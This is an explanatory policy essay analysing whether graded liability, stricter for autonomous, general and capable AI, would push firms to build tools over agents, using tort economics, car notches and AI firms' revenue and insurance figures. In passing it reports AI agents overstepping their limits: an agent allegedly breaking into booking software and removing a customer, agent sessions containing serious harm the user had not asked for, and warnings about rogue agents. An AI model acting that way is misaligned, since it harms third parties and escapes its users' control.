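# Whether graded liability can steer AI firms from agents toward tools

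## The proposal to grade liability, and how liability is meant to work

Liability law determines who pays when someone suffers harm. Some people who worry about advanced AI also want to use liability to influence which kinds of AI systems companies build. They distinguish agents, which carry out many-step tasks with little human direction, from tools, which stay under human control because they are passive, narrow or limited in capability. Under graded liability, the developer (the firm that trains the AI model) would face stricter legal responsibility for harm as its system became more autonomous, general and capable. The question is whether firms would build tools if agents cost them more in court.

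Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets out the proposal in detail. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, argues that governments should keep companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI). He takes the letters to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, properties that he says become dangerous in combination. Liability is one of four measures in his plan, along with an accounting system for the computing power used in AI, hard caps on that power, and safety regulation. He presents liability as the quick one to adopt, because developers already owe damages for harm they cause, and a legislature could clarify the rule for the most dangerous systems without first writing detailed technical standards.

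### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre gives each property a rough threshold in the appendices that open with *Compute accounting technical details*. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots meet this threshold, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, does not. A system has strong generality if it can perform a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't deliberately trained for. GPT-4 has strong generality, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, lacks it. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

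The law would treat creating or operating a system that is strong in all three properties as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, subject to strict, joint and several liability. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order work that endangers the public to stop. Those who create or operate systems that lack one of the properties could claim a "safe harbour" and face ordinary fault-based liability instead.

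| What the system lacks | Example | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full AGI | Strict, joint and several; personal liability for executives in grave cases |
| Capability | A trustworthy but limited personal assistant | Fault-based |
| Generality | A self-driving car | Fault-based, plus existing vehicle regulation |
| Autonomy | A capable, general system that is largely unable to act independently | Fault-based |
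| Two of the three | An auction-bidding bot | Fault-based, with a safe harbour that is easier to claim |

Two other safe harbours cover systems that the developer can show to be safe, secure and controllable, and models that use little computing power, at least ten times less than his proposed caps, which start at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training. Credible estimates suffice for the computing-power exemption. For every other exemption, the developer would have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the system deserves the exemption, and have it approved by an agency or an auditor the agency has accredited. The scheme therefore needs an agency from the start, which is slightly at odds with the claim that a legislature could act at once. The test for passivity is also stricter than it looks, because a model must remain passive "even under modest modification". A chat model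 that becomes an agent once someone connects it to a browser and a payment card would presumably fail.

Aguirre wants firms to build what he calls Tool AI instead. In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of the essay, he defines it as "a controllable tool for human use, rather than an uncontrollable rival or replacement". Either people stay closely involved and make the key decisions, or the system acts on its own within limits that carry a numerical guarantee, like the failure rates engineers publish for other safety-critical machines. He accepts that tools can be dangerous, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The definition also includes some systems that act alone, such as the bidding bot, so the strict rule would apply only to agents that are also general and highly capable.

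In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre then makes the prediction on which the proposal depends. He writes that the "likely (and hopefully!)" result is that companies will not develop full AGI until they can make it trustworthy, safe and controllable, because their own leaders would be at risk. The prediction therefore relies on the threat to individuals as much as on the financial threat to the company. He offers it as a plausible inference, without a model or a historical test.

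In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026). Developers would owe damages without proof of fault if a frontier model killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage or badly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill would apply to developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ operations in a training run, and to models that work across at least two cognitive domains and could do harm on that scale. It exempts models built for a single well-defined task. It mentions autonomy only in a clause that stops developers from arguing in their defense that the model acted by itself. A passive model that could help someone make a weapon might therefore be covered just as an agent would, so the bill would encourage firms to build narrow systems but not passive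 ones.

### How paying for harm changes what a firm does

Tort law lets the victim of an accident or other wrong recover the loss from whoever caused it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a small case from Australia. Someone who wanted a place in a fully booked fitness class asked an AI agent to get one, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed a customer who already had a place. Under negligence, the usual rule, that customer would have to show that a defendant had failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by releasing the agent without testing whether it would break into other people's systems. Under strict liability, the customer would only have to show that the defendant's system caused the loss, so even a careful developer would have to pay.

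Courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities. As precedents, Aguirre cites the transport of explosives, gasoline and radioactive waste, and the keeping of wild animals. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to extend the rule to AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. If Calo is right, the top tier of the proposal needs a statute.

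Joint and several liability deals with a different problem, harm for which several parties are responsible. The model maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task might all share responsibility for the hacked booking. Under this rule the victim can collect the whole sum from any responsible party, which must then recover the others' shares from them. If one of them is bankrupt, the remaining defendants bear the shortfall, not the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, recommends a version of the rule for negligent users and deployers of generative AI (deployers are those who put a model to use). Another reason Aguirre wants the rule is that he expects fault to be hard to trace, because nobody fully understands how these systems work and many people help build them. Anat Lior, a law professor at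 Drexel University, is less worried about proof, and told Axios that a court can often infer fault from the circumstances without looking inside the software, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

A firm that never pays for the harm it does has no financial reason to avoid it. Liability makes that harm a cost to the firm, like wages or electricity. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of the subject, models this effect. Let *x* be what the injurer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident does. The total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, and *x\** is the level of spending that minimizes it. Under strict liability, the injurer bears both terms and so chooses *x\** out of self-interest. Negligence leads to the same level of care if the court sets the required standard at *x\**, because spending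 less would make the injurer liable for the harm and spending more would bring no benefit.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of an activity they allow. Suppose a haulier carries gasoline. Proper care costs $20 a trip and leaves a 1-in-100,000 chance of a fire that does $3 million of damage, an expected harm of $30 a trip. Under negligence, a careful haulier never pays for a fire, and so makes every trip worth more than $20. Under strict liability, the haulier pays for the fires too, and makes only the trips worth more than $50. The trips worth between $20 and $50 cost society more than they bring in, and only strict liability stops them. In Shavell's notation, where *x\** is the cost of proper care and *p(x\*)h* is the expected harm, the benefit of the last trip equals *x\** under negligence and *x\* + p(x\*)h* under strict liability. Negligence doesn't stop the extra trips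 because courts mostly judge how carefully someone did a thing, and would struggle to work out how much of it they should have done.

Aguirre's proposal is aimed at this second kind of decision. Testing, monitoring and limits on access can make an agent safer, and all of them are forms of care. Building a tool instead of the agent is closer to taking up a different activity. A court could in principle hold that no reasonable firm would have built the agent at all, but it would then have to compare the social value of two product lines, a kind of calculation that Shavell thinks courts find difficult. Calo is more hopeful about negligence law, and told Axios that it can still push companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Those are also forms of care, so companies would build agents more carefully but perhaps build just as many.

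Graded liability favors tools over agents more than uniform strict liability would. If strict liability covered every AI system, a firm would pay for the harm done by its tools and its agents alike, and would compare the two amounts. Under Aguirre's tiers, a careful toolmaker pays nothing, while the maker of a highly capable general agent pays for all the harm the agent does. The financial advantage of tools therefore exceeds the real difference in harm by the amount of harm that carefully made tools still do.

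Even with that tilt, a firm under strict liability will still build an agent if the agent earns enough extra to cover the harm the firm expects from it. In Shavell's model, that is the right outcome. Aguirre makes the stronger prediction that firms will hold off altogether. For that to happen, the expected harm from AGI must be enormous, as he believes it is, and the people who run the companies must either believe this too or fear for their own money and liberty.

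### The law in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted liability for AI in general that becomes stricter as a system's autonomy increases. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have focused on companies' liability for harm, in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which instead requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws built on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability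 proposal*), and Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but neither is law. An EU directive due to apply this month will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software, but it has no tiers for autonomy. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act does tie responsibility to autonomy, but only for vehicles. It does this through the "Authorised Self-Driving Entity", which *Embodied AI* (2025) holds up as a model. Vietnam has perhaps come nearest. Under Article 29 of its AI law, in force since March 2026 and published in English by Báo Chính phủ, the deployer of a high-risk system must compensate victims even if it followed every rule. However, the law's risk classes depend on a system's field, users and potential impact, as Việt Nam News' *AI Law provides unified legal framework for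 AI deployment in Việt Nam* explains, and the deployer pays first, with a possible claim against the developer afterwards.

### What has to go right

Shavell's basic results describe an injurer who pays every time it does harm, and pays in full. Graded liability can move firms from agents to tools only if AI developers are in something like that position, and several other things have to hold as well:

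1. The liability gap, meaning the difference between the payments a firm expects from an agent and from a tool, must exceed the agent premium, the extra profit the firm expects from building the agent.
2. The firm must have enough money or insurance to pay for the harm it could do.
3. The firm must give very unlikely but very large harms their full weight when it decides.
4. Judgments must come soon enough to affect what the firm builds next, though Aguirre himself expects lawsuits to take years.
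5. The prize for reaching AGI first must not be so large that damages look trivial beside it.
6. Developers must remain liable for harms that no one could have foreseen.
7. The cost must reach the developer even when the victim sues a deployer.
8. Firms must respond by putting research money into tools, and not merely into lawyers and insurance.

If some of these conditions fail, a legislature could add licensing, which requires a firm to get official permission before it trains or releases a system. Aguirre, too, thinks regulation will be necessary in the end.

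## How a firm would choose between an agent and a tool

A firm that could build either an agent or a tool will compare what each would earn after paying for the harm it does. Let *E*ₐ and *E*ₜ stand for the yearly profits from the agent and the tool before liability, and *L*ₐ and *L*ₜ for the liability payments the firm expects from each. The tool is the better product if *E*ₜ − *L*ₜ exceeds *E*ₐ − *L*ₐ, which is the same as

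*L*ₐ − *L*ₜ > *E*ₐ − *E*ₜ

The firm builds the tool only if the liability gap, on the left side, exceeds the agent premium, on the right side. This assumes that a firm can choose how autonomous its system will be. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) supports this assumption, arguing that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A developer with a highly capable model can still sell it as a product that waits for approval before every action.

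Only the difference in liability between the agent and the tool affects which one a firm prefers to build. Suppose the tool would earn $3 billion a year before liability and the agent $7 billion, and a new law costs the maker of any AI product $2 billion a year. The firm would then earn $1 billion from the tool or $5 billion from the agent, so it still builds the agent. If the law costs $4 billion, the tool loses money while the agent still makes $3 billion. At $8 billion the firm builds neither. An equal charge never makes the tool the better product. It only shrinks the industry, and firms that can make only tools leave first. A rule that multiplies every payment works differently. Triple damages, for example, also triple the difference between the two liabilities.

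To find *L*, the firm multiplies four numbers for each kind of harm it might do, and adds up the results:

*L* = *p* × *s* × *k* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the harm happens in a given year, *s* is the chance that the victims sue and win, *k* is the amount they can then collect, and *d* is a discount for delay, since a dollar due in several years costs the firm less than a dollar due today. At an interest rate of 10%, *d* is 0.68 for a judgment four years away. Shavell's basic model assumes certain, full and immediate payment. In practice payment can fall short in all three respects, and because the factors multiply, modest shortfalls can greatly reduce what the firm expects to pay. If victims have an 80% chance of suing and winning, collect 80% of their losses, and wait long enough for *d* to fall to 0.8, the firm expects to pay only 51 cents for each dollar of harm.

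### An example with numbers

A hypothetical firm has an agent premium of $4 billion a year. Whether it sells an agent or a tool, the product will do some ordinary harm, such as deleting data, giving bad advice or botching purchases, and will carry a small risk of a catastrophe that does $5 trillion of damage. The figures are illustrative.

| Per year | Agent | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harms | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
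| Chance of the catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected cost of the catastrophe | $5 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Expected liability with full, immediate payment | $6 billion | $0.25 billion |

The gap is 0.8 + 4.95 = $5.75 billion, which exceeds the premium, so the firm builds the tool. With the profits assumed earlier, the agent would still make $1 billion a year after liability, but the tool would make $2.75 billion. Liability can therefore steer the firm without making agents unprofitable. These figures are based on strict liability for the tool as well. Aguirre's exemption for careful toolmakers would widen the gap slightly, to $6 billion.

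The result has less room for error than it seems to. The firm builds the tool only if it expects to pay at least 70 cents of each dollar of harm (4 divided by 5.75). At the 51 cents worked out above, the gap in expected liability is $2.9 billion, less than the $4 billion premium, so the firm builds the agent. The catastrophe accounts for 86% of the gap. Ordinary harms equal only a fifth of the premium, so the lawsuits a firm sees every year would barely affect its choice. To make up the rest, the firm would have to expect to pay about $3.2 trillion if the catastrophe happened. This assumes that it has, or can insure, that much.

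The firm would choose based on its own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If it put the agent's chance of catastrophe at 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, it would expect a gap of $3.25 billion and build the agent. Nobody can measure such a chance to within a factor of two, and the estimate would come from the people who want to build the agent.

### Whether more autonomy means more harm

In the example, the agent does five times as much ordinary harm as the tool and is a hundred times as likely to cause the catastrophe. The reasoning is that a person who checks a system's output can stop a mistake before it does damage. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) formalizes this by splitting risk into the chance that a system fails and the chance that a failure turns into harm at a given level of automation. A tool that suggests the wrong dose of a drug hurts nobody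 if the doctor notices. But if the doctor has stopped paying attention, the check prevents little harm, and the doctor may be more dangerous than the tool.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) model that possibility in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*. A manufacturer chooses its AI's level of autonomy and its price. The AI handles some situations alone, and in the rest the user has to step in, as a driver does when a partly self-driving car hands back control. The more the AI does, the less attentive the user is, and the more harm the user does when stepping in. Their introductory example has a low-autonomy and a high-autonomy version, with amounts in arbitrary units.

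| Autonomy | How often the user steps in | Harm each time | Expected harm | Development cost | Profit, no liability | Profit, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 12 | 5 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 6 | 25 | 7 | 1 |

The user would pay 40 to avoid all the work of stepping in, so a system that spares 40% of that work can sell for 16, and one that spares 80% can sell for 32. Without liability, the manufacturer subtracts only the development cost, and earns 11 on the low-autonomy version and 7 on the high-autonomy version. Under strict liability, the manufacturer also pays for the expected harm, which is 12 for the low-autonomy version and 6 for the high-autonomy version. It would then lose 1 on the low-autonomy version and earn 1 on the high-autonomy version, so liability pushes it toward more autonomy. The decision rule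 above gives the same answer with the signs reversed: the high-autonomy version earns 4 less before liability but saves 6 in damages.

This push toward autonomy depends on the price. At 16 or 32, every user buys, including the quarter who are "naive", meaning that they don't know they are inattentive and so don't value the AI's ability to spare them accidents. The other three quarters know their limits and would pay 42 for the high-autonomy version if the manufacturer bore the liability. Obidzinski and Oytana note that selling only to them raises the profit on that version from 1 to 2. They don't calculate the corresponding profit on the low-autonomy version, which is higher. Those users would pay 26 for it, and the manufacturer would expect to pay 12 in damages per user. Three quarters of the remaining 14, less the development cost, is 5.5. A manufacturer free to set its own price would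 therefore choose low autonomy even under strict liability. On these numbers, the push toward autonomy returns only if more than about 57% of users are naive.

In the general version of the model, a manufacturer that sells to everyone builds in more autonomy as its share of the liability grows, and reaches the level that is best for society at full liability. If it sells only to users who know their limits, the liability rule doesn't affect autonomy, because those users already factor the expected harm into what they will pay. When most users are naive, heavy liability may lead the manufacturer to drop the product. In an extension where users choose how closely to watch the system, they watch it less closely as the manufacturer's share of the liability grows.

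The main assumption is that harm occurs only when the user intervenes. This excludes harm the AI causes by itself, which is what graded liability is meant to deter. Even under this assumption, autonomy reduces total harm only if the number of interventions falls by a larger factor than the harm per intervention rises. In the example, interventions fall to a third while the harm from each rises by half, so total harm falls. If the harm from each had tripled, total harm would have stayed the same.

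Now suppose the AI also makes mistakes, and each situation it handles alone causes an average harm of 15, half of what the inattentive user of the high-autonomy version causes. Expected harm is then 18 for both versions. If the AI's average harm is above 15, the more autonomous version is more harmful, and the usual assumption behind graded liability holds. Obidzinski and Oytana's result therefore carries over to software agents only if the agent is better than a distracted person by enough to make up for acting alone more often.

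For some everyday work, an agent supervised by an automated check may be safer than one whose user approves each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares these two ways of supervising an agent that writes and runs software. Users approved 97% of the requests they saw. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests, much like the fading attention in Obidzinski and Oytana's model. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

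Anthropic sells the product, the testers had no code of their own at stake, and people who choose automation may use the agent for different work. The difference in the experiment is probably too large for these factors to explain. But both groups used an agent, so the study compares an inattentive human supervisor with an automated one. A tool that leaves the real decisions to a person might hold that person's attention better. Users rejected 39% of the overall plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

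Suppose the assumption is wrong about ordinary harms and the two figures in the running example are reversed, so the agent does $0.2 billion of ordinary harm a year and the tool does $1 billion. The gap falls to $4.15 billion, and the firm still builds the tool, but only just. Whether autonomy raises the risk of catastrophe matters far more. Evidence about deleted files doesn't settle that question, and a model in which the AI never does harm can't settle it either. If autonomy also lowered the risk of catastrophe, strict liability would favor agents, and this argument implies that it should.

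### Designing to sit just below the line

A firm can choose from many levels of autonomy, but the decision rule treats the agent and the tool as two separate products. Aguirre's tiers draw a sharp line across that range between fault-based and strict liability, a jump that economists call a notch. The obvious response is to build the most autonomous product that still falls under fault-based liability.

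Carmakers have done much the same with fuel economy. Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, studied the US Gas Guzzler Tax, under which a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon owed $4,500 and a car rated at 14.4 owed $5,400. They found significantly more models just on the favorable side of these steps than a smooth distribution would produce, and the best-selling cars were the most likely to be there. When Canada introduced similar steps in 2007, apparently to the industry's surprise, carmakers modified models that were close to a threshold. Some firms have gone further and invented new products. After Indonesia taxed cars more heavily than motorcycles, manufacturers began selling a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. In Chile, which taxed cars more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats.

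An AI firm would have more to gain than $900 a car. Suppose the firm in the running example adds an approval button to its agent, and users press it without reading. The button annoys some customers, which cuts profit by $0.5 billion a year, and the expected harm stays at $6 billion. If regulators and courts accept the button as human oversight, and the firm has otherwise taken care, it keeps $3.5 billion of the premium and pays nothing for the harm, which makes the disguised agent the most profitable product. Strict liability without tiers would give the firm no reason to add the button, because it would owe the same $6 billion either way.

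Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, expect something like this under the EU AI Act, whose definition of an AI system refers to autonomy. They describe how a firm could add a "human veneer", a person who formally makes the decision but mostly follows the machine's advice. The system might then escape the Act without becoming safer. Because the Act is new, they have few documented cases and argue mainly from other industries. The safety case in Aguirre's plan gives some protection against this, but only if the examiner looks closely at what users actually do. Customers could also remove the button after the sale.

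New York City has tried drawing a line like this for software that screens job applicants. According to SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, the city's law was going to cover most such software, but late in the drafting the city narrowed it to software used without any human oversight. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted the bias audit the law requires. The missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke the law or added token reviewers, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software. That discretion also means an outsider can't distinguish a real human check from a nominal one, or either from disobedience.

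A legal line between agents and tools can also lead firms to actually remove autonomy. US regulators treat software that makes diagnoses on its own as a medical device, but largely exempt software that only informs a clinician. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* object that developers remove useful features, such as time-sensitive alerts, to stay exempt. The foundation favors light regulation and presents this as a drawback. It is also evidence that such a line can steer firms toward tools, although patients may be worse off as a result.

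The closest parallel to graded liability is in cars. With a Level 2+ system, the car may steer and brake without the driver's hands on the wheel, but the driver must keep watching and remains liable. With Level 3, the driver can look away under certain conditions, and the manufacturer is liable while the system is active. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW and Mercedes-Benz are withdrawing Level 3 from models due for a facelift this year and offering advanced Level 2+ systems instead, and that Stellantis shelved its Level 3 program in 2025. It names liability as a main reason the two technologies have diverged. But BMW's head of research said demand was too weak to make Level 3 profitable, and Stellantis cited cost, the difficulty of validation and limited interest. A Level 3 system cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved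 German motorways. Liability probably contributed to those limits and to the cost of validation, but the case can't show that liability alone would have been enough to make the carmakers withdraw Level 3. Mercedes also hasn't given up on autonomy. WardsAuto reports that it is moving engineers to later Level 3 and driverless systems.

The new BMW system drives hands-free at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance. The driver is still legally in charge, and the system depends on the kind of attention that Obidzinski and Oytana expect to fade. In their hypothetical example, expected harm is 10 with no AI, 12 at low autonomy and 6 at high autonomy. If real systems follow the same pattern, a liability threshold just above low autonomy would lead firms to cluster at the most dangerous level.

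Sallee and Slemrod accept that notches are simple to administer and easy to notice, but consider them an inefficient substitute for a smooth schedule. Ordinary strict liability is already smooth. A slightly more autonomous system that does slightly more harm costs its maker slightly more, and no official has to decide whether it counts as an agent. In the running example, strict liability for both products produces a gap of $5.75 billion, and exempting the careful toolmaker adds only $0.25 billion. That gain is small, given that the exemption also creates a cutoff that could save a firm billions if it can disguise its agent as a tool. The main argument for the tiers is that they spare toolmakers and the courts a large number of claims over ordinary harm.

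Sparing toolmakers from liability has a drawback when users trust the tools too much. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models an AI that advises users but leaves the decision to them. If users judge its accuracy correctly, the law can place all the liability on them, because they will pay more for a tool that lowers their risk of liability, and the manufacturer will invest the right amount in accuracy. If users overestimate its accuracy, they check too little, and the manufacturer can profit from their mistake by making the tool less accurate than it should be, or in some cases more accurate than is worth the cost. Shifting some of the liability to the manufacturer can then improve the tool and, under certain conditions, the user's effort.

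## What AI liability costs today and what agents earn

The running example uses invented figures. Real figures for both sides of the decision rule have to be estimated, because developers' accounts combine revenue from agents with revenue from other products, and most of their legal costs are unrelated to autonomy. Even rough estimates show a large imbalance. Agents bring in tens of billions of dollars a year, while the big claims against developers so far are for harms that a passive tool could also have caused.

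### Revenue from agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026 and had to disclose its finances. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, or $68 billion a year at that pace. By the end of October, the yearly pace had risen to $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

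The published split of Anthropic's revenue is by method of payment. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, puts usage-based charges at 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions at 21%. Neither share measures revenue from agents, because a company that pays by usage may run an agent for days or just sort its email, and a subscriber may only chat or may hand whole projects to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

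Asplund estimates in *Anthropic's ChatGPT* that Claude Code was earning at a rate of $400 million a year in July 2025, 8% of Anthropic's total. Its revenue doubled in the first weeks of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*. By February it was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If the share has stayed at 18%, Claude Code now brings in about $12 billion a year.

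That is probably too low for agents as a whole. Other companies build coding products on Anthropic's models and pay by usage. Two of them, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, supplied about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in annualized revenue in 2025, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins*. Anthropic also released an agent for office work, Claude Cowork, in January 2026. Anthropic told investors that customers adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code, according to Rijo (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, but business users who don't write code still bring in less than $75 a month each on average. Counting all usage-based revenue as agent revenue gives $54 billion a year, which is probably too high. Half of total revenue, $34 billion, is a reasonable guess between the two.

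The guess about agent revenue will get harder to improve. In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat application, so that a user can move from a question to a multi-step task in the same conversation. Once the two are merged, even Anthropic may struggle to tell which revenue came from an agent.

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI also sells a coding agent, but more than a billion people use its chat product every week, so agents probably make up a smaller share of its revenue than of Anthropic's.

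### How much of that revenue a tool would keep

Agent revenue overstates the agent premium, because a developer that gave up agents would keep some of that revenue. A tool version of Claude Code could still plan, write and explain a change to a program, and leave the programmer to run it. Many customers would pay for that, though they would probably use it less. An agent calls the model many times while it reads files, edits them and runs tests, so a customer's spending can grow even if no more people use the product. With a tool, usage depends on how fast people can ask questions and check the answers.

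The loss also depends on what rivals sell. Sacra notes that many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. If only one of the two dropped agents, it would lose much of that work to the other. A liability rule that covers every developer gives customers fewer alternatives, so a developer that switches to tools keeps more of its revenue and the premium is smaller. For the same reason, the premium would be larger under a single state's rule than under a national one.

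A developer that sells less also needs less computing power, so its profit falls by less than its revenue. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. If it could save all of that on every dollar of lost sales, it would lose 42 cents of profit for each of those dollars. This assumption understates the profit Anthropic would lose by switching from agents to tools. The 58 cents include the cost of training, which would be the same for a tool built on the same model, and Anthropic has already promised to buy or lease hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing capacity.

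| Per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent revenue | $12 billion | $34 billion | $54 billion |
| Share a tool would keep | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Revenue lost | $3 billion | $17 billion | $40 billion |
| Agent premium, at 42 cents per dollar lost | $1.3 billion | $7.1 billion | $17 billion |

The shares in the second row are guesses, and they matter as much as the revenue figures. The running example's premium of $4 billion falls between the low and middle cases. Anthropic's adjusted operating income, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable donations, was $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or $10 billion a year at that rate. With those costs included, the company had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. A premium of $7.1 billion would be most of the $10 billion in adjusted income.

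### What developers have paid, and for what

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors. Its insurance did not cover all of it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement equalled a third of the company's 2025 revenue, or about eight days of sales at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter Anthropic recorded a larger charge, $2 billion, for matching its employees' donations to charity.

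The settlement has almost no bearing on the choice between an agent and a tool, because a passive chatbot trained on the same books would have led to the same claim. More such costs may follow. Anthropic told investors that courts have not yet settled how copyright applies to training (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, in the newsletter post *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). A developer can't avoid that risk by making its product less autonomous.

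Most of the other prominent claims are about chatbot conversations and AI summaries. Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer, sued Google for $110 million because an AI summary above the search results falsely stated that a state attorney general was suing the company, according to Riedenstein's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (2025). The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

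A chat-only system could cause every one of these harms. If the states win large sums, the cost of selling chat to the public will rise, and a developer might respond by concentrating on coding agents for businesses, whose users are adults at work. The current suits could therefore push developers slightly away from tools and toward agents.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the worst AI incidents are becoming more serious, citing a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 and wrongful-death suits in 2025. The trend is real, but these examples also came from conversation. The hacked fitness-class booking in Australia is a better example of harm from autonomy, though the loss was only a place in a class. When both tools and agents can contribute to a type of harm, only the extra harm from agents counts toward the liability gap. If criminals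 could commit 100 frauds with a tool and 150 with an agent, the gap includes only the additional 50.

Anthropic told investors that customers and users could sue over rogue agents and that the legal framework is uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). In its words, "These autonomous capabilities could increase the potential for harm". It also isn't sure that its contracts would protect it, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Its list of risks runs to 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. But a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to list every risk it can think of, since investors can sue over the ones it leaves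 out. The warnings show that Anthropic regards autonomy as a separate source of liability, but they don't include an estimate of its size or probability.

### What insurers charge, and why they exclude AI

An insurance premium could provide the missing number. Courts deal with past harm, but an insurer has to estimate next year's claims and loses money if its estimate is too low. The premium is roughly the expected loss plus the insurer's expenses and a charge for the capital it holds in case of a bad year.

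Most agent risk has no premium of its own. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that insures AI, write that ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies cover it, and that insurers priced those policies without considering agents. A few specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total.

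Because of those limits, even a well-calculated rate would leave out most of the expected harm. In the running example, the agent's 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe has an expected cost of $5 billion. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays only the first $50 million, so the catastrophe adds just $50,000 a year to its expected claims. A premium that correctly priced the insurer's risk would therefore reflect only a hundred-thousandth of the catastrophe's expected cost. Anthropic has told investors that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

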